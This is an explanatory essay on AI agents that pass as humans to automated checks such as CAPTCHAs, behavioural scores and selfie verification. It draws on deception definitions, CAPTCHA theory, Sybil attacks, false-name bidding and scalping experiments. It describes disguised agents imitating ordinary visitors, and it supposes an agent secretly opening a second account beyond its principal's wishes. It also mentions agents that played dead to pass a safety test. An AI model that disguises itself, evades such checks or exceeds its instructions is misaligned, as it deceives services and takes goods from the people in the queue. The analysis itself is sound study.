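# AI agents that pass as humans to other machines

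## What it means for one machine to pass as a human to another

Many online services admit people and turn away programs. Ticket sellers, consulates that book appointments online and companies that give each new user some free computing cannot have an employee check every visitor, so they use software to decide whom to admit. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as browsing or buying, to reach a goal. They can now use the same websites as people, through the same browsers. When the screening software treats an agent as a person, one machine has passed as a human to another. Computer security researchers have studied automated visitors since the 1990s. Research on deception by AI systems is newer and mostly concerns human victims.

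### One ticket

Suppose a fan tells an AI agent to buy her a concert ticket, and the seller allows only one per person. This example is invented, but the kinds of checks in it exist.

1. The agent opens the seller's site in a browser. Software reads the technical details that arrive with the request and compares them with those of known automation tools.
2. The agent fills in the sign-up form with the fan's name, email address and phone number. The site displays a puzzle, and a program marks the answer.
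3. The sale opens and the agent joins a virtual queue. Software records how the pointer moves and how the typing flows, and estimates whether a person is producing them.
4. At checkout the site demands a live selfie, and perhaps a photo of an identity document. Ticketmaster runs a check of this kind through a company called Persona. According to IBTimes Australia's *Ticketmaster May Ask for a Photo ID and Selfie Before Buying Tickets*, Persona compares the selfie with the document, and the name on the account must match the name on the document, though most fans who trigger the check need only the selfie. The agent has no face, so it passes the request to the fan, who takes the picture.
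5. Software looks for an earlier purchase on the account, finds none, counts the account as one person who has not yet bought, and issues the ticket.

No employee of the seller took part. At the fourth step, a real person's face passed the check, but this showed only that there was a person behind the account, not that a person was operating the browser.

The fan is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The client is whatever makes the request, which could be a person's browser, a simple script or, as here, an AI agent. The verifier is the automated system that decides whether to treat the client as human, and in this sale it consists of several programs, some from outside companies. The service owns the tickets, sets the rule and acts on the verifier's output. The other people in the queue never exchange a message with the agent, but one of them goes without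 a seat if the agent gets one.

A verifier can treat a machine as human (false acceptance), which mostly harms the other people in the queue, or treat a human as a machine (false rejection), which harms the person turned away. The one-per-person rule adds another difficulty because one party may control many apparent persons, which security researchers call Sybil identities. The singer Raye complained of "hundreds of thousands of fake registrations" for a single London show, according to LBC's *Viagogo calls for ticket market overhaul after Raye’s ‘absurd’ anti-bot measures*.

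### How a client conveys "I am human"

Clients rarely state that they are human. The verifier infers it, through five main channels:

- The user-agent string is the text by which a browser or program names itself to a website. The client can write anything in it, so it exposes only those programs that name themselves truthfully.
- Browser and movement signals include the path of the pointer, the order and speed of clicks, the rhythm of typing, and the traces that automation tools leave in a browser. A verifier can combine them into a behavioural score, an estimate of how likely the client is to be automated.
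- Challenge answers come from a CAPTCHA, a challenge set and marked by a computer and meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.
- Conversation matters in support chats and online interviews, where the replies themselves are the evidence. In an inverted Turing test a machine, not a person, judges whether a conversation partner is human.
- Account credentials, such as a password, an access token or a checked identity document, tie a request to a known person. An agent that holds the credentials inherits the tie.

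Zohaib Ahmed describes employees who connect agents to their work email in Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*. The agents inherit the employees' credentials, so in most logs "it just looks like that person being very busy". Only the pace reveals the agent, which might read 400 emails in two minutes at three in the morning.

Ahmed, who runs the detection vendor Resemble AI, sorts agents by how they present themselves. Declared agents identify themselves in the user-agent string or a signed header. Undeclared agents neither identify themselves nor hide, and they leave the usual traces of automation tools. Disguised agents alter their identity or browser traces to imitate an ordinary visitor. He claims that detectors built around a human-or-not decision often miss undeclared agents and almost always miss disguised ones, but he gives no figures,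 and as a vendor he has a reason to make the claim. The categories are still useful because they depend on the signals an agent sends, not the model it runs, so the same agent could be declared on one site and disguised on the next.

The amount of AI at either end varies. A bot is any automated client, and a scripted bot follows fixed rules without a language model. Ahmed, like many in the trade, uses "bot" only for the scripted kind. Ticket resellers were using scripts to pose as crowds of human buyers long before language models could browse. Global News' *Meet the man who introduced concert ticket-buying bots* traces the practice to Ken Lowson, a reseller whose company, Wiseguy, began in 2001 with form-filling scripts on four computers. Specialist ticket bots now open hundreds or thousands of accounts and simulate that many people waiting in line.

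Verifiers vary just as widely, from a single rule that rejects certain user-agent strings, to statistical models trained on the behaviour of past visitors, to a language model that reads a transcript. Evidence about one pairing of agent and verifier carries over poorly to another. For example, a detector that stops scripts by their regularity may do badly against an agent that chooses its steps as it goes, and a rule that no script ever got past may fail against an agent that reads the page.

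### When passing counts as deception

When software mistakes a program for a person, the program has not necessarily deceived it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives a causal definition, in which a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to form a belief that conflicts with the sender's own and to take an action that is reasonable given that belief and that benefits, or could benefit, the sender. The receiver may be a person, an evaluation system or another AI agent. Neither definition requires the sender to have intentions, so both can be applied to language models even though philosophers disagree about whether these models have any.

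The causal version sets intentions aside but still compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, and it is hard to say what a ticket-buying script believes. A simpler working definition compares the receiver's belief with the facts. Under this definition, a client deceives a verifier when the signals it sends or withholds lead the verifier to mistake a machine for a person, and the client or its principal gains from the mistake. The definition includes the principal because the gain, such as a concert ticket, may be of no use to the agent itself.

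Silence is hard to classify under any such definition. An agent might drive a standard browser, send the browser's standard user-agent string, and never reach a page that checks whether a human is present. Chen and colleagues count strategic silence as deception, so the classification depends on whether the agent's silence is strategic. They offer three observable marks of a strategy: the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. An agent that identifies itself on sites that welcome agents and stays silent on sites that refuse them shows all three. An agent that has no means of declaring itself and behaves identically everywhere lacks the first mark, and it seems fairer to call the result the verifier's error. That judgment changes if the developers left out the means of declaring because sites refuse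 declared agents, since the strategy is then the developers'.

The fan's own agent is a different case, because she is entitled to a ticket and gets exactly one. The verifier wrongly concludes that a person is working the browser, but the seller's rule of one ticket per real person is still met. She may still gain from the mistake at others' expense if the agent can watch the sale at hours and speeds that she could not manage. If it gives her no better chance than she would have had by hand, she has gained some free time and nobody in the queue has lost anything. Both cases count as "deception" under the working definition, but the wrong done in each is very different.

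Sellers have trouble acting on that difference. In Expansión's *ChatGPT comprará tus boletos a conciertos en 2030* (2026), Sam Crowther, founder of the cybersecurity company Kasada, says that when demand is massive, a hoarding script and a legitimate order from one user's agent are practically indistinguishable, so protection systems block all automation. Such legitimate orders may become common. PYMNTS's *Concert Fans Put AI in Charge of the Tickets Search* reports that 45% of consumers are comfortable letting an AI agent complete a purchase, although 95% have at least one concern about it.

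A filter that rejects any request whose user-agent string contains a listed word has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear how anything could give it a false one. Park and colleagues relax the requirement of having beliefs only for the deceiver, and their definition still refers to beliefs in the deceived. Their appendix offers a solution, though they use it for a different purpose. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays, and an internal label "human" that controls what the service does next plays a limited version of that role. Representationalists, who think beliefs are mental representations with meaning and causal powers, would probably not count the label as a belief. The false belief could also belong to the seller's staff, who rely on the filter and think they are selling to people.

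Researchers already use the word "deception" when the receiver is a simple program. Most of the examples that Park and colleagues collect have human victims. Meta's system CICERO, for instance, explained a ten-minute outage to players of the board game *Diplomacy* by saying it had been on the phone with a girlfriend. But the examples also include agents that learned to play dead during an automated safety test that would have eliminated them for replicating too fast. An experimenter can measure such deception by counting false acceptances, without deciding what the verifier believed.

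### How the judge became a machine

The imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) has a human interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often.

On the web, the judge had to be a program because no person could examine every request. In *Verification of a human in the loop* (1996), Naor proposed that users answer a challenge before a web service processes their requests. The challenge should be easy for humans, but the best known programs should fail on a non-negligible fraction of instances. The search engine AltaVista built the first practical system of this kind to stop bots from registering web pages automatically.

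In November 1999, the website Slashdot ran an online poll asking which graduate school in computer science was best. It recorded voters' IP addresses to prevent repeat votes, but had no test to tell people from programs. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote another. MIT won by 124 votes. Both schools had more than 21,000, and no other school reached 1,000. The story comes from *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues. Reference works often date the term to that paper, but the group had introduced the idea in 2000, and an April 2002 article, *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, already used the word, an acronym for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart".

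The paper's own contribution was a formal definition. A verifier *V* is a program that interacts with a client and outputs either accept or reject. The success of a client *A* is the probability, over the random choices on both sides, that *V* outputs accept. *V* is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if two conditions hold:

- At least a fraction α of the human population has success greater than β.
- Anyone with a program whose success exceeds η could use it to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard.

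The security lies in the gap between β, the human success rate, and η, the rate for programs. If the gap is positive, repetition widens it. A program that passes one challenge in ten passes two in a row only once in a hundred tries. More generally, the verifier sets *m* challenges and accepts a client that passes more than *k* of them. To push both kinds of error below a small number ε, the number of challenges needed is of order

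*m* = O( ln(1/ε) / (β − η)² ).

If people solve a puzzle with probability 0.9 and programs with probability 0.1, the gap is 0.8. If programs improve to 0.85, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the bound on the number of puzzles needed grows by a factor of 256. Nobody will solve that many puzzles to buy a ticket. If programs become better than people at the puzzles, repetition makes the test worse, because each further round removes a larger share of humans than of machines.

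Von Ahn and colleagues wrote that nobody can prove that a program cannot pass a test that humans pass, since the human brain is itself a program that passes it, and that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. Their definition also tolerates some false rejection, because it does not require that the remaining 1 − α of the population be able to pass. For example, a colour-blind person may do badly on a test that uses colours. The definition does require the verifier's code to be public, with only its random choices hidden. Behavioural scores usually do not meet this requirement, since their makers tend to keep the signals and weights private.

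### Mixed motives and the duty to declare

A CAPTCHA treats every program as an adversary, which fits the poll better than the fan. She wants to buy what the seller wants to sell, and they disagree only over who may do the clicking and how many seats one party can take. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call such situations mixed-motive in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on how people and machines might work together for joint benefit. They argue that the fundamental problem for communication in these situations is the incentive to deceive and the resulting risk of being deceived. In pure conflict, messages are useless because each side does better to ignore whatever the other wants it to hear. As interests converge, cheap talk (messages that cost nothing to send) becomes more informative. When interests only partly conflict, a costly signal can sometimes be credible,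 as when a student's grade serves as evidence of aptitude.

A user-agent string is little evidence that a visitor is human, because a program can send any string it likes with almost no effort. A solved CAPTCHA was stronger evidence while solving one was much harder for a program than for a person, but it becomes as weak as the user-agent string as that difference disappears. A selfie matched to a passport is harder to fake, but it also takes honest buyers' time and reduces their privacy.

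Dafoe and colleagues ask whether machines should have to declare their identity and commit to avoiding deception, and how anyone would reinforce such norms, but leave the question open. Park and colleagues later supported "bot-or-not" laws, which would require AI systems to be clearly distinguishable from humans, though they had mainly human audiences in mind. If a sale blocks all automation, as Crowther describes, an agent that declares itself to the verifier is certain to lose a ticket it might have got by keeping quiet, an awkward consequence that declaring to a person need not have.

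The 2020 agenda points to two lines of work on this problem. Mechanism design studies rules under which telling the truth is each participant's best choice, and some cryptography lets a party prove one fact while keeping the rest private. Two later proposals use cryptography. A signed agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which a website can check against a registered key. A seller can use the signature to identify the agent, but not to determine how many people are behind it. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, and it need not reveal who. It does not show whether that person or her agent is at the browser, but a seller can enforce a limit of one ticket per person without knowing this.

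## Theory of why posing as a human pays, and which allocation rules invite it

Economists model the verifier's problem as a signalling game. One side has a type, here human or machine, that the other cannot observe, and it can send a signal whose cost depends on that type. Even a simple version of the game explains why a CAPTCHA that protects a newsletter can fail to protect a concert sale.

### What the signal has to cost

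Each arriving client is human with probability *h* and a machine otherwise. It can send a signal that it is human, such as a solved puzzle, which costs a person *c*ₕ and a machine's operator *c*ₘ. The verifier then admits or refuses the client. Admission is worth *v*ₕ to a person and *v*ₘ to a machine's operator, and a refused client gets nothing.

Suppose the verifier admits every client that sends the signal. People send it if *c*ₕ < *v*ₕ, and operators have their machines send it if *c*ₘ < *v*ₘ. The types separate when *c*ₕ < *v*ₕ but *c*ₘ > *v*ₘ. People signal, machines don't, and the verifier makes no mistakes even though it never observes anyone's type. The types pool when *c*ₕ < *v*ₕ and *c*ₘ < *v*ₘ. Every client then signals, and the share of humans among them is *h*, the same as if the verifier had required no signal.

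Whether the cost deters an operator depends on the prize. A puzzle that costs an operator 1 euro keeps out a spammer who would gain 10 cents from a newsletter account, but not a reseller who would gain 200 euros from a ticket. A harder puzzle usually takes people more time as well, while better AI models tend to lower only *c*ₘ.

Once the types pool, the service has no good option left. If it gains *g* from admitting a human and loses *l* from admitting a machine, admitting everyone is worthwhile only if *h* > *l*/(*g* + *l*). Below that threshold, there can still be an equilibrium in which some machines signal and the service admits a random fraction of the clients that signal. That fraction can be no larger than *c*ₘ/*v*ₘ, because otherwise every machine would signal. With a cost of 1 euro and a prize of 200 euros, the service would turn away 99.5% of the people who solved the puzzle, and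 most people would presumably stop solving it.

### Errors and repeated tries

Real verifiers make errors in both directions, so a better description uses rates. Let *r* be the rate of false rejection and *a* the rate of false acceptance. Of all clients, a fraction *h*(1 − *r*) are humans who get in and a fraction (1 − *h*)*a* are machines that get in. The share of humans among admitted clients is therefore

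*h*(1 − *r*) / ( *h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)*a* ).

If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of humans and wrongly accepts 10% of machines, and half of all clients are human, then 90% of the clients it admits are human. With the same error rates, that figure drops to 51% if one client in ten is human, and to about 9% if one in a hundred is. This is a problem for ticket sellers because high resale prices attract machines, which lowers the human share of clients when tickets are scarcest.

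Those figures assume one try per client. If a machine can try 20 times, and each try is independent with *a* = 0.1, it gets in at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A human who fails once will nearly always get in within two more tries. With equal numbers of humans and machines, retries cut the human share among admitted clients from 90% to about 53%, close to the 50% expected with no verifier. Repetition helped the verifier in the CAPTCHA definition of von Ahn and colleagues because the client had to pass several challenges, but here it helps the machine because one pass is enough.

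Independence is a strong assumption, because a machine that fails when its browser leaves a telltale trace will probably fail the same way on every try, and one that passes will keep passing. Real retries therefore gain less than the formula predicts. The cost calculation depends less on this assumption. If each try costs *c*, a successful admission costs *c*/*a* on average, and trying again is worthwhile as long as *a* times the prize exceeds *c*. With a ticket worth 200 euros and *a* = 0.1, any try that costs less than 20 euros is worth making.

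### One party, many names

If a service limits tries per account, each new account brings a new set of tries. Under a rule of one ticket per person, it also brings a new claim to a ticket.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, worked out when a computer can tell that two remote parties really are two. He was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which many computers share storage or computation and keep several copies of everything in case one participant is hostile. The copies are no protection if one participant secretly holds all of them. In his model every message arrives, honest participants present one identity each, and dishonest ones present as many as they can. Nobody has physical knowledge of anyone else, and no trusted authority vouches for anyone. The only direct way for two parties to prove that they are distinct is to do something together that one of them could not do alone, such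 as solving two computing puzzles within the time limit for one. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system accepts can present ρ identities (rounded down).
- If the tests do not all take place at the same time, a single party can present any number of identities, because it frees its resources after each test and uses them again.
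- If *q* accepted identities can vouch for a new one, then *q* dishonest parties can create any number of identities. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough resources.
- If honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest dishonest party can present about *C*/*q* identities, where *C* is the number of honest participants.

He concluded that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions that no large system could meet.

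The first two results apply closely to a ticket sale. The weakest participant the seller must accept is somebody with an old phone and a slow connection, while an operator who rents servers may have thousands of times those resources. Registration usually stays open for days, so the tests are far from simultaneous. Sellers therefore rely on outside authorities, such as phone companies, email providers and governments. Douceur allows for this reliance but warns that it is easy to overlook. His example is a storage system that identified each participant partly by its network address. The system therefore depended on the central allocation of addresses, which a proposed change to the internet's addressing rules would have undermined.

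Resource tests may still be worth having. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, several researchers recommend them as a minimal defence, meant to discourage multiple identities rather than prevent them. This is often too weak for peer-to-peer storage, where an attacker may need only a limited number of identities to succeed. But a ticket seller loses in proportion to the number of false buyers, so a test that only reduces their number still helps.

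Changing names also lets a person leave a bad reputation behind. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large online community in which new names are free. In every period, random pairs of members play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the partner loses 1. After each period, a fraction α of members leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of any name.

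With fixed names, total cooperation is stable as long as α is at most 1/2, because members can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period. With free names, it is no longer stable, because a member can cheat, take the extra point, and return under a new name that looks exactly like a newcomer's. Cooperation could survive under a harsher rule, where everybody defects for good after a single defection. A cooperative member then expects to earn 1/α in total, while a cheat earns 2 and then nothing. But one malicious member or one mistaken keystroke would end cooperation for the whole community.

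Friedman and Resnick therefore add a small, constant rate of mistakes or malice. They prove that, with many players who have finite lives, no equilibrium then sustains substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues", accepting poor treatment until they have built up a good record. Honest newcomers are thus treated poorly because other people can easily replace their names. A computing company imposes such dues when it keeps new accounts on low limits until they have paid a few bills. A free trial instead treats newcomers better than established customers, which rewards every new name.

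They discuss two solutions. One is an entry fee, which lets members trust newcomers but excludes people who would have gained only a little from joining. The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, a certificate unrelated to the holder's real name. A provider issues each person only one per community. Personhood credentials are a later version of this idea.

The third result is that a buyer can gain from bidding under extra names in an auction that allows bids on bundles of items. In a single-item auction, extra names don't help, because a second bid from the same buyer can only raise the price. In *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) studied bids that one bidder submits under several identifiers, such as several email addresses. They began with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which each winner pays the loss that its presence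 causes the other bidders. Bidding one's true value is always the best policy in this auction, and the goods go where they are worth most, but neither property is guaranteed when bidders can use false names.

Suppose, for example, that two adjacent seats are for sale. A couple values the pair at 100 and a single seat at nothing, while a reseller values the pair at 80. If both bid honestly, the couple wins and pays 80. If the reseller instead bids under two names, 70 for one seat each, the bids total 140 and beat the couple's. Each name pays only for the harm that it alone causes the other bidders. If one name were absent, the couple would win and get a value of 100. Because that name is present, the other bidders get only 70 in total, so it pays the difference of 30. The reseller gets both seats for 60, even though the couple values them more.

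Yokoo and colleagues also proved that no auction of this kind can both resist false names and always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) had already proposed a design that gives up some efficiency to resist false names. In the paper's simulations, it did better than the crude alternative of always selling everything in one bundle. *Characterizing False-name-proof Allocation Rules in Combinatorial Auctions* (Todo, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2009) later showed that a condition called subadditivity characterises the allocation rules under which bidders never gain from using extra names.

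### How many identities are worth having

Most concerts do not use auctions of this kind, and the incentive is easier to calculate for a lottery. Suppose 5,000 people enter a lottery for 1,000 tickets, limited to one per entrant, so each person has a 20% chance. An operator then adds 5,000 machine identities that the verifier accepts as people. Each person's chance falls to 10%, and the operator can expect to win 500 tickets. If it can resell each ticket at a profit of 200 euros, its expected resale profit is 100,000 euros.

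The operator gains less from each further identity, because a new one competes with the operator's other identities as well as with people. With *k* identities, the operator expects 1,000*k*/(5,000 + *k*) tickets, and one more identity adds about 1,000 × 5,000/(5,000 + *k*)². At *k* = 5,000 this is 0.05 of a ticket, worth about 10 euros. Adding identities stops being profitable once the next one costs more than the expected value of the tickets it adds. If each identity costs *c* euros, the most profitable number is √(10⁹/*c*) − 5,000.

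| Cost of one identity (euros) | Most profitable number | A person's chance | Tickets the operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| 1 | about 26,600 | 3.2% | 842 |
| 0.10 | 95,000 | 1% | 950 |

A verifier raises the cost of each accepted identity by rejecting some tries. If a try costs 1 euro and the verifier accepts one machine in ten, an accepted identity costs 10 euros on average and the operator stops at 5,000 identities. If machines improve until every try succeeds, the cost falls to 1 euro and the operator wants more than 26,000. A mediocre verifier is therefore still useful, even though thousands of machines get past it.

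The table assumes a single operator. Many small operators would do more damage, because each would ignore how its new identities reduce the others' chances. They would keep adding identities until each one earned only what it cost. If an identity costs 10 euros, they reach that point at 15,000 machine identities, when a person's chance of a ticket is 5%. The operators then spend 150,000 euros on identities, which equals their profit from resale. The table also assumes a resale profit of 200 euros per ticket no matter how many tickets are resold, which probably overstates the incentive in the bottom rows.

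The seller could keep every machine out by charging 40 euros per entry. But a fan with a 20% chance of winning would pay that only if the ticket were worth at least 200 euros more to her than its price. This would exclude fans who value the ticket less, as Friedman and Resnick describe. A flat, non-refundable fee costs people and machines the same, so it selects those who value the ticket highly, including a reseller with a 200-euro margin.

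### Speed and transferable names

The operator in the lottery has the further advantage of being able to sell a ticket won under an invented name. Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, examined what happens when an operator cannot do this. They began the work after the German Foreign Office asked them to look at how resellers were taking free visa appointments at its consulates.

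Their model has *n* seekers who each need one of *m* appointment slots. Each seeker's value for a slot is private, but everyone knows the distribution of these values. One scalper, a firm that wants slots only to sell them, can pay a cost to enter the market. If it enters, it announces a price, and each seeker decides whether to buy from it or apply herself. The scalper then submits its applications, including as many under fake names as it likes, and the booking system allocates the slots. The scalper refunds any customer who gets no slot.

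In the immediate system, which is ordinary first come, first served, the scalper's software is faster than any person and can take all *m* slots. It books them under fake names, then cancels each one and immediately rebooks it in a customer's name, so the booking matches the customer's identity documents at the counter. If the entry cost is not too high, the scalper enters and books every slot. Seekers who value a slot above the scalper's price buy one, and the rest get nothing. The scalper can create this shortage even when there are enough slots for everyone.

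The alternative is a batch system, called "deferred" in the 2019 paper. The office collects applications for a period, perhaps a day, and then allocates the slots, by lottery if there are too many applicants. A cancelled slot goes into the next batch, so the scalper cannot pass it to a particular customer. The scalper can only apply once in the customer's own name, which gives her the same chance as applying herself, so she has no reason to pay. Flooding the system with fake names hurts the scalper, since the fake applications compete with those of its paying customers. In equilibrium, the scalper stays out of the market.

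The scalper can profit if slots go to whoever is fastest or if it can change the name on a booking, so the batch system has to prevent both. If slots still went to the fastest but names were fixed, seekers would know that they could not win the race and would hire the scalper in advance to book in their real names. If a lottery allocated the slots but the scalper could change names, it would enter the lottery under many names and sell the slots it won, like the operator with 5,000 identities. Releasing slots at unannounced times does not help either, because it favours whoever has software watching the site around the clock.

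The model has a second equilibrium, in which the scalper threatens to block the whole system with fake applications unless somebody buys. It can make this threat because a scalper without customers loses nothing by submitting a huge number of them. One purchase is enough to stop it, and in expectation only about one seeker pays. In the online appendix to the published article, Hakimov and colleagues show that, when seekers outnumber slots, the scalper's revenue from this threat cannot exceed 0.55 times the highest value any seeker places on a slot. If entering the market costs more than that, staying out is the only symmetric equilibrium outcome. This bound is reassuring if the scalper is a firm with staff and offices, but less so if software brings the cost of entry close to zero. That is a natural worry with AI agents, though the paper does not discuss them.

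### The appointment experiment

The equilibria assume that everyone works out what everyone else will do. To test whether people behave this way, Hakimov and colleagues ran ten laboratory sessions in Berlin with 24 participants each. They divided the participants into 40 groups of one scalper and five seekers, who kept their roles for 40 rounds. Every round offered four slots. All five seekers needed a slot in half the rounds, and only three did in the other half. Seekers drew values between 50 and 100 points. A scalper paid 150 points to enter and chose a price between 15 and 85.

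Each group played a block of five rounds under each of the four combinations of booking system and demand, then repeated all four blocks. The figures below come from the repeat. When there were five seekers, the researchers divided the seekers' payoffs by 0.8, since at most four could get a slot.

| System and demand | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit per round | Seekers' average payoff | Predicted payoff |
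|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, 5 seekers | 79% | 22.8 | 37 | 18 |
| Immediate, 3 seekers | 47% | about −20 | 55 | 25 |
| Batch, 5 seekers | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 | 75 |
| Batch, 3 seekers | 7.5% | −10 | 74 | 75 |

Scalping was profitable in only one of the four conditions, the immediate system with more seekers than slots. Scalpers who entered under the immediate system nearly always booked all four slots, as the model predicts. Under the batch system with five seekers, 29 of the 40 scalpers entered in the first round they played and only 6 in the last. In the 137 rounds in which a scalper entered under those conditions, it made a profit in 2, and the profit was 15 points.

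The seekers refused to buy more often than the theory predicts. Under the immediate system, they refused in about a quarter of the cases where the price was below their own value, although buying was almost always the only way to get a slot. The researchers suggest that some wanted to punish the scalper or discourage high prices, and others may not have expected the scalper to book every slot. These refusals partly explain why the scalpers earned 22.8 points when the model predicts about 70. Real visa applicants who have a deadline and never meet the same scalper twice would probably refuse less often.

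With five seekers, both systems filled about 90% of the slots, but under the immediate system the slots went to people who valued them more, because price determined who got them. This is a drawback of the batch system only if a consulate should favour applicants who can pay, and Hakimov and colleagues think it should not.

The experiment provides good evidence about incentives but none about software, because the rules gave the scalper its speed and its power to rename slots, and no verifier tried to detect anything. Every group also used the systems in the same order, immediate before batch, so experience could account for some of the apparent effect of the system. That seems unlikely to explain much, since scalpers went back into the market when the immediate system returned in round 21 and left again when the batch system returned.

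### Deposits, auctions and names at the door

Offices that want to keep instant booking often consider a deposit, refundable when the applicant turns up. Hakimov and colleagues modelled a deliberately harsh version, in which the scalper loses the deposit on every slot it books under a fake name, even if it later sells the slot. If there are at least as many slots as seekers, any deposit drives the scalper out, because its threat to block unsold slots is no longer believable.

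When slots are short, scalping often survives a deposit. In one worked example, 20 seekers want 15 slots, which they value at amounts spread evenly from 10 to 100. The scalper pays 100 to enter the market, and the deposit is 2. The scalper charges 28, and everyone who values a slot above 35.5 buys. A seeker who values a slot at 36 has a 21% chance of getting one if she applies herself and a 97% chance if she pays the scalper. Paying is slightly better for her, even though it leaves her a surplus of only 8. The scalper sells about 14 slots and expects a profit of 259. A much larger deposit might change that, but poor applicants would also find it harder to afford. Under the batch system, the same small deposit removes the blocking threat, and the scalper stays out in every symmetric equilibrium.

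A deposit is weaker still for concert tickets. The seller returns it when somebody uses the ticket, even if that person isn't the original buyer, so a reseller forfeits only the deposits on tickets it fails to sell.

If an auction raises the price until demand matches supply, a bidder using a false name wins nothing it can resell at a profit, and the seller hardly needs to know who is human, except when selling goods in bundles. Economists therefore tend to read a busy resale market as a sign that the original price was too low. Charging a fixed price is not enough to prevent resale, and scalpers in China have resold fixed-price hospital appointments for up to 50 times their face value. But public offices usually cannot auction passport appointments, and many performers do not want only the richest fans in the hall. Every other rule in this section keeps the price below what some people would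 pay, and the machine's operator wants to profit from the difference.

A waiting list also gets rid of the scalper, because a cancellation moves everyone up one place, so the scalper cannot direct the slot to a customer. It has other problems, mainly that people do not know when their turn will come, so they join long before they need to. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rented flat has reached 20 years, parents put newborn children on the list.

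Named tickets remove the resale margin if somebody checks the name when the ticket is used. Nobody can use a ticket won under an invented name, so invented identities are unprofitable however little they cost. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021), a summary of the published article, notes that the batch system probably will not work where staff cannot verify identity at the appointment, and gives concerts and major sporting events as cases where checking everyone is too burdensome. A selfie check at purchase is only a partial substitute. It raises the cost of each identity, but if the buyer can still transfer the ticket afterwards, a reseller who recruits enough people to take the selfies keeps the margin.

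Even if names cannot be changed after purchase, a reseller can exploit first come, first served by taking orders in advance and charging for its speed. For a scarce good at a low price, the theory therefore favours a lottery combined with a name check at the door. It then hardly matters whether software or a person filled in the form.

### Agents that act for one person each

All these models treat a machine as a false claimant or as a tool of somebody who collects claims. Dafoe and colleagues expected instead that machine agents "will often act on behalf of particular humans". Suppose each of the 5,000 people in the lottery sends her own AI agent, which enters once in her name. Every client is now a machine, and everyone's chance is still 20%. The formula for the share of humans among admitted clients gives zero, but the tickets still go to the people the seller wanted to reach. A verifier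 that kept the agents out would protect nobody and turn away 5,000 customers. The seller's loss comes from the number of claims per person, which neither *a* nor *r* measures.

Honest agents can change who wins even when everyone follows the one-per-person rule. Under first come, first served, suppose half of the 5,000 fans have agents that always arrive before people do. Those 2,500 fans share the 1,000 tickets, so each has a 40% chance, and the others have none. Once everyone has an agent, the average chance is 20%, but the tickets go to the owners of the fastest agents. A lottery removes the advantage of speed, but if agents make entering so easy that 10,000 people enter instead of 5,000, each person's chance still falls to 10%, the same drop that the operator with 5,000 false identities caused.

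The two-type signalling game cannot represent such agents, because its only message is "human". It would need a second message, meaning "a machine, acting for one real person who has not yet bought", with backing that a reseller could not easily copy.

The models also treat the principal and the client as one player who decides how many identities to create. But a fan might tell her agent to do whatever it takes to get a ticket without asking for a second account. The agent might open one anyway, because a second entry nearly doubles its chance of getting a ticket. If the seller found out, the fan, not the agent, would lose the ticket.

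## Experiments on AI agents facing automated human checks

To open a second account, the fan's agent has to pass the sign-up checks again. The theory takes the agent's chance of passing, the false acceptance rate, as given. Researchers have tried to measure this rate by running agents against real and imitation checks. Their results range from 0% to 100%, largely because different checks measure different abilities and some don't measure ability.

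### What each kind of check measures

A distorted-text puzzle tests whether the client can separate and recognise letters that ordinary text-reading software gets wrong. The best-known system, reCAPTCHA, began in 2007 with puzzles of this kind, each showing two words from scanned pages. reCAPTCHA already had the correct reading of one word and used it to mark the answer. Text-reading software had failed on the other, so visitors who passed also helped to digitise old newspapers and books.

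Image selection tests object recognition. In reCAPTCHA's second version, which Google introduced in 2014, visitors select the grid squares that contain, for example, traffic lights. The software first checks cookies and how the browser draws graphics. Many visitors seem low-risk and only have to tick a box, while the rest are shown a puzzle.

Audio puzzles test speech recognition and exist for people who cannot see the pictures. Interactive puzzles require the client to slide a piece into a gap, rotate an object or swap two tiles. A client can work out the solution and still fail by dropping the piece a few pixels off.

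The third version of reCAPTCHA shows visitors no puzzle. It runs in the background while they load pages and click buttons, and gives the site a behavioural score, which the site can use as it likes. Systems of this kind use device signals, such as the browser's technical details and network address, and many also use movement signals. The score reflects how closely the client resembles earlier human visitors, not whether it can do something machines can't. A person with an unusual browser or habits may therefore fail. Google's software reportedly favours people who are signed in to a Google account and treats those who hide their network address as riskier.

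### Results before AI agents

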